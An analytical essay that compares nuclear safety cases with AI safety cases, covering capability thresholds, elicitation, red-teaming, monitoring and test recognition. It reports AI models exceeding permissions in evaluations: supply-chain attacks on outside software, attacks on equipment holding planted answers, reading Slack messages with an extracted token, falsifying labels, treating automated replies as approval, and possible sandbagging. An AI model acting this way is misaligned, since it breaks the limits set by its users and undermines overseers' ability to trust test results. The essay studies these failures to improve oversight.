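Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that if one fails another still works. Like separately written versions of a program, the layers may not fail independently. A single flood can disable all the layers it reaches, as the tsunami disabled generators and switchgear at Fukushima. Layers therefore protect best against an unlisted threat if they differ in design and stand in different places. One air-cooled generator on higher ground at Fukushima survived the flood, and operators used it to cool Reactors 5 and 6.

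Probabilistic risk assessment, which ONR calls probabilistic safety analysis, addresses the problem of many small exclusions by adding up the risk from all the sequences analysts model. For a power reactor, ONR expects analysts to include external events beyond the design basis if these could realistically cause a significant release. It also expects them to identify any single class of accident that contributes about a tenth or more of the total risk. The method cannot reveal a threat that nobody has put into the model, such as an overlooked tsunami, because that threat adds nothing to the total.

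Severe accident analysis depends least on a list of threats. Analysts start from a damaged plant, for example one with no electricity and a core that has begun to melt, and ask what the staff could still do. They do not need to know whether an earthquake, a saboteur or a design mistake caused the damage. In its draft, ONR notes that many different initiating events lead to a limited set of severe accident states, so a manageable number of measures can cover them, including structures under the reactor that catch and cool molten fuel. ONR also tells analysts not to dismiss a state just because it seems rare, since the earlier analyses "may be incorrect or incomplete".

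The IAEA has a related category called design extension conditions, introduced in the 2012 edition of SSR-2/1. These are accidents outside the design basis that designers must still plan for, using best estimates instead of cautious ones. According to IAEA (2020), the 2012 and 2016 changes also require designers to "practically eliminate" sequences that could lead to an early or large release. ONR accepts a claim of practical elimination if the operator shows that the sequence is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence, but meeting a numerical target is not enough.

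All these analyses go out of date. British operators review their safety cases periodically, usually every ten years, and ONR's draft asks them to revisit the design basis where a hazard is changing. For example, if the sea at the coastal plant rises by half a metre, a flood that would once have reached 4.5 metres will reach 5 metres. On the invented curve, water then reaches 5 metres about once in 3,000 years instead of once in 10,000, even though the plant is unchanged and its equipment passes the same tests as before.

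### The US rule on beyond-design-basis events

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for events worse than their design bases. It later wrote these orders into section 50.155 of its regulations, a rule that took effect in 2019 and was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. Owners must plan for losing all AC power and, at the same time, normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away the plant's heat. They must be able to keep the reactor cores and spent fuel pools cool and the containment buildings intact, for every reactor on the site at once, and to read the water level in the pools remotely.

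The plan assumes that a plant has lost power and cooling, whatever the cause. US plants keep portable pumps and generators that staff can connect in various ways, and the industry stores more equipment at two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix. This equipment would help after a large earthquake or an event that nobody had listed.

But the rule requires owners to protect the portable equipment from natural events only up to the severity assumed in the plant's design basis. If a plant's design flood is too low, a larger flood could ruin the portable pumps along with the installed ones, and the staff would have to wait for help from elsewhere. NRC staff had drafted a version that would have required owners to account for their newly estimated flood and earthquake hazards. The commissioners removed this requirement in January 2019 by three votes to two, and left the agency to deal with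 those hazards plant by plant.

### The 1996 letters

A design basis helps only if the plant still matches it. In the mid-1990s, the NRC found that the Millstone plant in Connecticut did not match its safety documents, and by the spring of 1996 all three of its reactors had shut down. The agency suspected other plants had similar problems.

In October 1996, the NRC wrote to the owners of US power reactors and gave them 120 days to answer questions under oath. It asked how they controlled design changes, and why they believed that their operating, maintenance and testing procedures reflected the design basis and that their equipment was consistent with it. It also asked how they found and corrected problems, and how well all these processes worked.

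These questions are hard to answer from an operating record. An owner might have replaced a pump years earlier with one that delivered less water, without checking the accident analysis. The new pump could run well every day and pass a test whose pass mark came from the pump's own specification. The owner would discover the mistake only by comparing the pump's flow with the flow the accident analysis required. Neither the letters nor an operability check could show whether that required flow was itself too low.

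### Changes in the US in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. He wanted it to include numerical thresholds that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to section 50.2. Draft guidance would use thresholds to sort events into these two groups and set out a less demanding assessment where the risk is lower.

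This would bring US practice closer to Britain's. The existing US criteria for natural hazards start from the worst events on record, so they depend heavily on how far back the records go. A stated frequency is easier to compare between sites and to challenge, though it also gives owners clear grounds for leaving an event out. Related draft NRC guidance on siting would require equipment whose failure would do more harm to withstand rarer events. That is a sensible use of money if analysts can tell in advance which failures would do more harm.

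Other changes would give owners more control over the analysis. The NRC would no longer require every applicant to study accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops, and would let them propose a different accident for the systems that control the chain reaction. Owners could also change some calculation methods without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. The quality of those programmes would matter a great deal, because at Diablo Canyon the choice of damping values decided whether equipment passed. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

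The president's order also called for a faster route to approval for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has tested and that have been shown to function safely. The NRC's final guidance on this route took effect on 23 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The route is voluntary, and the NRC describes the guidance as a roadmap to its requirements, so a successful test does not by itself earn a licence. A demonstration reactor that runs well for a year gives useful evidence of how the design starts, stops and carries away heat. But a severe earthquake is unlikely in that year, and a commercial copy may be built on different ground.

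## When can a safety case do without a list of threats?

The best reason for leaving threats out of a safety case is a bounding argument, which shows that the system would not endanger the public whatever happened to it. For example, a bottle holding a trace of radioactive material is no danger to the public even if the laboratory around it burns down. Its owner does not have to study fires, earthquakes and saboteurs one by one, because none of them can release more than the bottle contains.

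Let *q* be the amount of dangerous material, *B(q)* the most harm that this amount could do, and *T* the most harm that would be tolerable. The argument has two premises:

- For every condition *c*, the harm under *c* is at most *B(q)*.
- *B(q)* is at most *T*.

If both are true, the harm is tolerable under every condition, including conditions nobody has thought of. Unlike TEPCO's analysts, who needed to know how high a tsunami could reach, the owner of the bottle does not need to know what might happen to it.

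### Sorting facilities by what they contain

The US Department of Energy uses this reasoning to decide how much safety analysis its own nuclear facilities need. Its *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets out the method. Category 1 facilities, such as the department's larger reactors, could cause significant harm off site. Category 2 facilities could cause significant harm across the site, and Category 3 facilities could do so only near the facility itself. A facility below Category 3 is exempt from the department's safety-basis rules.

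For most facilities, the category depends on how much of each radioactive isotope is present. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that, if released, would give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem (100 mSv), about what the average person in Britain receives in 37 years. Analysts calculate the dose from each of five exposure routes and use the highest, which comes from food for caesium-137 and from direct radiation for cobalt-60. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that would give 1 rem to someone just under 300 metres away.

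| Isotope | Category 3 threshold | Category 2 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 61.9 curies | 20,800 curies |
| Cobalt-60 | 290 curies | 258,000 curies |

(A curie measures how fast material decays. The 61.9 curies of caesium weigh about 0.7 grams.)

The 1992 edition of the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1027-92* says that the Category 3 threshold was designed to exclude facilities that "cannot have a significant radiological impact outside the facility".

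Most facilities hold a mixture, so staff divide the amount of each isotope by its threshold and add the results. Suppose a store holds 30 curies of caesium-137 and 100 curies of cobalt-60:

- 30 ÷ 61.9 + 100 ÷ 290 = 0.48 + 0.34 = 0.83 (before rounding)

The total is less than 1, so the store is below Category 3. Then a hospital offers it another 15 curies of caesium:

- 45 ÷ 61.9 + 100 ÷ 290 = 0.73 + 0.34 = 1.07

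The delivery would put the store in Category 3, although neither isotope reaches its own threshold. The operator can refuse the delivery, or accept it and do the extra safety analysis. Taking the caesium for only one week a year would not change the category, because the department categorises a facility by its maximum inventory.

At no point did the staff ask what might release the material, or take credit for the store's sprinklers and air filters.

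### What the thresholds assume

The thresholds do depend on some assumptions about accidents. Those based on people inhaling or eating the material include a release fraction, which is the share that would escape. The Category 3 threshold for cobalt-60 has none because it is based on direct radiation. For phosphorus-32, the standard assumes a volatile form and a release fraction of one half. If a facility holds it as a solid, analysts may be able to justify a fraction of 1 in 100, which would raise the Category 3 threshold from about 12 curies to 600.

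To make that change, they have to study the accidents, natural events and outside hazards that could disturb the material. They cannot dismiss a physically possible operating accident just because its chance is less than one in a million per year. The same analysis can put a facility in a higher category if much of its material could escape more easily than the standard assumes. But a facility that starts below Category 3 normally skips this analysis, so where a threshold includes a release fraction, the exemption depends on that fraction being high enough.

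Staff can also leave some sealed sources out of the total if the containers meet set standards for heat and impact. These standards are a small design basis. If a facility could expose the containers to worse conditions, analysts have to show that the containers would survive events such as drops, punctures, fires and earthquakes.

Uranium and plutonium need a separate check because enough of either in one place can start a chain reaction. Above certain masses, a facility goes into Category 2 unless its staff can rule out a chain reaction. If they argue that the nature of the work rules one out, they may rely on the material's chemistry and physics but not on engineered safeguards.

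The 30-metre distance is an assumption too. A thief could carry the caesium into a crowded railway station, so a store exempt from accident analysis may still need guards.

These assumptions weaken the claim that inventory alone is enough to show harmlessness. I still find the method convincing for accidents, because the assumptions are written down and other engineers can check them.

### The inability argument, step by step

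In AI, the equivalent claim is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that existing models lacked the capabilities to pose certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were therefore enough to support a safety case for those risks, though AISI expected that much more capable models might need other arguments.

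Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They count a system as unable to do something only if it couldn't do it even without safeguards, much as the Department of Energy ignores a store's sprinklers.

The developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer must show that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the risk models that need the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model cannot help with these, it probably cannot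 help with harder ones.

A developer can't test an AI model by letting it attack a power grid, so it chooses proxy tasks. In the template these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how well people at each skill level perform without the AI model. In an invented example, non-experts solve 10 of 50 exercises on their own and apprentices solve 25, so the claim fails if the AI model helps non-experts solve 25.

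Next, the developer decides how to run the test. People can work through the exercises with the AI model's help, or the model can work as an agent, alone or with hints. The template includes agents because an attacker with some technical skill could build one, and the agent might do better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

The developer then has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. If the system could face a sophisticated attacker, testers should try better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on relevant examples. They should continue until more effort brings little improvement. In the invented example, an agent might solve 12 exercises at first, 19 with tools and 22 after further training.

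The extra training also guards against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Training on correct solutions would make it harder for a model to hide its ability, although this can fail if the solutions suit the model poorly.

The agent solved 22 exercises, fewer than 25, so if the exercises and the elicitation were good enough, the AI model cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice. If the same holds for all the other risk models, conventional cyberattacks pose no unacceptable risk.

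The remaining attacks are novel ones, which use methods nobody has seen. The developer cannot write tests for these, so the template relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case, and taking the model offline in an emergency. This part of the template allows harm to begin and depends on a quick response, so it is not a bounding argument. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might come too fast and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. If a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep running their copies.

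### Where the threats return

An inability argument removes some causes from consideration. The developer need not ask whether the model would try to attack a power grid, or whether a user could trick it into trying, because the model would fail either way. But the developer still has to list attackers, methods and targets. The developer cannot measure "ability to cause harm" without first deciding which harmful tasks to test, unlike a store's staff, who can measure its caesium without imagining a fire.

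The list may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret from developers. The step from easy risk models to hard ones also assumes that what is harder for people is harder for AI. An AI system might be very good at something experts find hard even though it is poor at something beginners find easy.

The proxy tasks then have to represent real attacks. In a practice exercise, the player knows there is something to find, which a real attacker may not know. Developers who want to release a model also have a reason to choose tasks the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders check the selection.

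Users can also make a model more capable after the test. A government might train it on a private collection of software weaknesses that the testers never saw. In the invented example, the model would need to solve only three more exercises to reach the apprentice level. The template's remedy is a cautious threshold. A developer who set the limit at 18 instead of 25 would have stopped this model.

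The threshold also does not account for the number of users. A model that helped 100,000 non-experts complete 20 exercises each instead of 10 would pass, even though together they might do more damage than one apprentice. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks as a subject for further research.

Several of these weaknesses are acknowledged in the template itself. Buhl and colleagues likewise do not claim that a safety case like their own sketch of an inability argument would be sound, even for near-term systems.

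### Three conditions for a bounding argument

A bounding argument needs a measurable quantity, a true upper bound on the harm that quantity allows, and a trigger for withdrawing the argument when the quantity grows too large. These requirements are easier to meet for radioactive inventory than for AI capability.

| Condition | Radioactive inventory | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Curies of each isotope | Scores on tasks chosen by testers |
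| True upper bound | Nothing can release more than the store holds | A test shows the least the model can do |
| Trigger for withdrawal | The sum of ratios reaches 1 | The model reaches a threshold, often one stated in words |

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. If an agent solves 22 exercises, the testers know that the model can solve at least 22, but not that it cannot solve 30, because someone might later find a better prompt. More elicitation narrows the gap between measured and actual ability, but the result is still only a lower bound. By contrast, a store that holds 30 curies of caesium cannot release more than 30, whatever a saboteur does.

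Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, and the amount in a storage facility rises only if someone brings more in. Staff can check each delivery. By contrast, an AI model's useful capability can rise when an outsider writes a better tool for it, and the developer may never find out.

Inventories can be hard to measure, especially in old buildings. The Department of Energy cites the discovery of unexpected material during decommissioning as a reason to recheck a facility's category. But once staff find the material, they can measure it and repeat the sum.

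Developers can sometimes get a firmer bound by limiting what an AI system can reach. A shopping assistant with a prepaid card that holds £50 cannot spend more than £50 with it, however capable the model is. The developer can measure this spending, knows its maximum, and can reconsider the risk whenever someone adds money. The bound covers only spending on that card, so the assistant could still reveal the customer's address.

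### How far inability arguments reached in 2026

For cyberattacks, the argument no longer works for the most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first of the company's models to reach that level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, is listed on OpenAI's *Security* news page under 1 September.

On 5 November, a few customers whom OpenAI had vetted gained access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in discovering weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (Mehraj, Reuters) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only "High". OpenAI said the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A developer cannot argue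 that such a model is unable to help a data analyst find weaknesses.

OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If so, a test of the general model would have understated what a specialised version could do. Few attackers have OpenAI's resources, but a government might.

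Inability arguments have lasted longer for the most severe biological and chemical risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In September, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model released in November, had not reached CB-2.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is mixed. Anthropic had teams use the model in research exercises, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

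In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The store's staff can give that number for their caesium before each delivery. If nobody can give one for an AI model, each new model can be slightly better than the last without the developer ever having to withdraw the argument.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. The Department of Energy also revised its thresholds in 2018, using newer data on radiation doses, but it kept the limits of 1 and 10 rem, so readers can see that the tolerable harm stayed the same. AI has no agreed unit of harm like the rem. Goemans and colleagues stated their thresholds in words because they thought nobody could yet assess numerical ones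 reliably, and they accept that words leave a lot of room for interpretation.

Testing may also be getting harder. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often said they suspected they were in a test than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately do badly on it, though this finding does not show that either model hid any ability.

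Below CB-2, Anthropic no longer argues that its models are unable to help. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote, in its October filing to sell shares to the public, that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and companies have legal reasons to describe risks fully in these filings, but the statement is consistent with Anthropic's finding on CB-1.

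A developer in this position has to rely on safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. It must specify which attackers and tricks the safeguards have to withstand, and make sure the safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The lapse would not have mattered if the model had been too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

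## What do behaviour tests of an AI model leave unspecified?

A model that can do serious harm may still never do it. To support the claim that it won't, developers put the model in many situations and record how it acts. These records show how the model currently behaves, but they don't specify the situations in which it must behave well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, is one of the most detailed published records of behaviour tests. In most of the tests, OpenAI compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

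### Red-teaming, audits and monitoring

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts on biological, violent and cyber topics to trick Astra into giving dangerous help. Some attackers changed tactics after reading Astra's replies. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 attacks that hid harmful instructions in material a model would read while coding or operating a computer. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

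These tests use existing attacks and simulated users, with no real money or data at stake. The testers also choose how long the attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would rise to more than 99% in 1,000. The true figure would be lower if the successes came from a few weak scenarios, but 15 attempts are poor evidence of what an attacker could achieve with thousands.

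In a behavioural audit, testers give the model a chance to break a rule and see whether it does. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby test equipment that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

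Auditors can also look for misconduct in ordinary capability tests. AISI did this with its cyber exercises, which have clear rules and an intended route to the solution. According to The Decoder, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to get around the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

An audit of this kind uses scripted tasks and planted or simulated tools. There is usually no real user, and the stakes are fictional. Auditors often pick hard cases on purpose, so the percentages they report do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in normal use.

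Monitoring a model in use covers requests from real users, with real tools and stakes. OpenAI runs automatic monitoring for misconduct on all external use in which Astra operates tools. However, harm may already have begun when a monitor flags it. A monitor also finds only what it was designed to recognise. For example, Anthropic searched a large group of transcripts for public IP addresses and other signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. Such a search would miss misconduct that left none of these signs.

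To get some of the benefits of monitoring before release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation for each task and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 and Sol 73, and gave neither any at level 4.

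These inputs are more realistic than an auditor's script, but they all come from one company's staff. Because only the final turn is new, the simulation also cannot test what happens when Astra's own earlier choices cause problems during a long task.

### Deployment is far larger than testing

If 1,000 test requests produce no harmful answers, the 3/*n* rule puts the chance of a harmful answer below 0.3% per request. At that rate, a billion requests could produce three million harmful answers. OpenAI found no level-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, which is much stronger evidence, but by the same rule the true rate could still be as high as about 55 flags per million tasks.

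Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to expose the problem. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast rare behaviour from a much smaller test. A language model chooses each word at random, using probabilities that it calculates. Researchers can therefore work out the chance that a request will produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model has never given that answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For *n* requests with elicitation probabilities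 *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to elicit harmful behaviour, and a larger deployment will include requests that are even more likely to elicit it. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of eliciting the behaviour rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

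Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. In the pattern Jones and colleagues found, it falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests.

| Requests | Size of exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
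| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answer. If the tester measured each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, they could forecast that a deployment of 100,000 requests would include one with a probability of about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test, not just two points.

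The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small samples to forecast the highest probability that any single request in a much larger sample would elicit the instructions. When they used 900 requests to forecast this probability for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

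They also tested their forecasting method on behaviour that no attacker had asked for. They gave a model up to 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, though a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model does in a real job.

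A factor of ten is a wide margin of error if a single harmful answer is intolerable. The experiments also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but real ones can be millions of times larger. More importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same mix as those in the test. The method can correct for a test that is too small, but not for one with the wrong kinds of request. The forecast may therefore miss requests from an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, or from a customer who finds a new use for it.

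### The model may recognise a test

Every test differs from real use, if only because it is a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a developer could run millions of them and still not learn how the model behaves with customers.

Researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the maximum reasoning setting and 41.1% at the setting below, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the latter. Because of these rates and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

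A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. Let *m* be the observed rate of falsification and *s* the share of runs in which it recognises the test. The rate in the remaining runs is then:

- *m* / (1 − *s*)

With *m* at 0.17%, the rate in unrecognised runs would be 0.34% if Astra recognised the test in half of all runs, and 17% if it did so in 99%. It is impossible to tell from the written reasoning which is closer to the truth, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

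OpenAI's simulation with employees' tasks holds up better. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI compared only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

OpenAI also checked directly how realistic the simulation was. It showed Sol pairs of recordings, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly chose the simulated recording 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation, Sol would have been wrong half the time, so this is good evidence that the tasks looked real. The evidence would be stronger with a judge at least as good as Astra at noticing clues.

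Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may be careless because it expects no real damage. The true rate of misconduct might therefore be higher or lower than the observed rate, so a reviewer can't correct for recognition simply by adding a safety margin.

### Conditions change conduct

This problem affects the most alarming result about Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack outside targets when its only assignment was a cyber exercise. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so its actions had no real effects. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity, to see what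 the model would attempt without them.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

The attack rate depended heavily on the instructions. In figures OpenAI had published earlier that month, Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. AISI later reported a much higher rate of 29.2%, so the two publications may count attacks differently, and their figures should not be compared with each other.

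Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers had specified the exercise but provided no one who could refuse a request.

If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, AISI's test overstates the danger in real use. AISI thinks the model might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. Even in the first case, outsiders' safety would depend on Astra never mistaking a real system for a simulated one.

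Different tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. The table gives misconduct rates. The results for the first four tests are from OpenAI, and those for the last are from AISI.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get past a block by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks equipment holding a planted answer | 55.4% | 0% |
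| Causes an unintended outcome in office software, with rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completes an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In both the third and fifth tests, the model faces a very hard hacking problem and could try to solve it by attacking something it was not assigned to attack. Yet Sol did much worse than Astra in OpenAI's version and much better in AISI's. The tests differ in their targets, tools and instructions, and the published results do not show which difference reversed the models' ranking. A buyer who wanted to know which model was more likely to stay within its assignment would get opposite answers from the two tests.

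Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied the effect of conditions more systematically. They chose 12 features of a model's situation and built 11 test environments in which they could change each feature separately. Some features affected the model's incentives, such as whether its goals conflicted with those of the people in charge or whether anyone was watching. Others, such as the date of the scenario, did not. They varied the features at random across more than 600,000 tests on 23 models, which let them estimate the effect of each one.

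AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving a model an explicit goal, or implying that the people around it wanted something different, each changed the odds of misconduct by a factor of about 1.5. An increase of that size would raise a 2% rate to about 3%. Telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of and encouraging it to consult people also had large effects. Features related to incentives explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour and the other features explained the rest, though the split depended on which features the researchers chose.

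This approach is better than collecting isolated examples of misconduct because it shows which conditions matter and by how much. But 12 on-or-off features give 4,096 combinations in a single environment, and the researchers could not measure the effect of a feature they had not thought to vary. AISI based its September test on misconduct that earlier models had shown, and it acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

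*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. It assumes only that an AI agent is competent at what it does, and derives how much an observer can infer from the agent's past behaviour. The observer can predict only a range of possible behaviours in a new situation, and would need further assumptions about how the agent understands the world to narrow that range.

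Testers may not know which conditions they have tested. In December, AISI reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. AISI had instructed the models to attack the network, so the result concerns their ability, not their conduct. But a mistake in the router's settings had given them a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers also gave agents missing or false information in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems during tests. OpenAI reports that the agents in AISI's test had not been told how they could use the open internet. Anthropic reports that testers had wrongly told Claude it had no internet access.

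### When experience beats foresight

Direct experience can still be better evidence than an argument that the developer has foreseen everything. In one of the replayed employee tasks, Astra was asked to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. It extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. OpenAI found the problem by replaying thousands of ordinary requests, whereas an analyst listing threats in advance would be unlikely to include a request about duplicate notifications.

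Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before it let staff use the model widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long jobs on a network were hard to test in 24 hours. The institute says that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main safeguard, and it argues for gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

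The case for relying on experience requires future use to resemble the tests. Let *r* be the rate of harm in the kinds of use that the developer has tested, and *u* the share of future use that is of some other kind. If nothing is known about the other kinds, the developer has to allow for harm every time they occur, so the overall rate could be as high as:

- (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

Suppose tests support an *r* of 1 in 10,000. If *u*, the share of future use that is unlike the tests, is 1%, the upper limit is about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from that untested use. The limit stays below 1 in 1,000 only if *u* is below 0.09%.

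A developer can sometimes check this. For example, a shop might use a model only to answer questions about deliveries, with read-only access to its order records. Staff could draw about 3,300 recent requests at random and compare them with the kinds they had tested. If every request matched, the 3/*n* rule would put *u* below about 0.09% with 95% confidence. Staff would need a written description of the tested kinds, including the tools and permissions involved, because otherwise they could stretch the definition of a match until every request passed. They would also have to repeat the check after changing the model or giving it new tools.

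The same shop could test its forecasts by using January's requests to predict the rate of some minor error in February, then comparing the prediction with the actual rate. A good match would support the assumption that customers' requests were not changing much, at least for common errors.

A new general-purpose model is harder to check before release. Customers may give it jobs that no earlier model could do, which the old records won't include. Customers may also give it wider permissions because they trust it more, so the same mistake could do more damage. OpenAI treats its employee simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because the public uses the model differently.

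The assumption that the tests represent future requests is weakest for deliberate attackers, who adapt to the defences they meet. Even if the tests matched last month's requests perfectly, they would not show what attackers will send next.

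## How do AI safety cases specify what a system must withstand?

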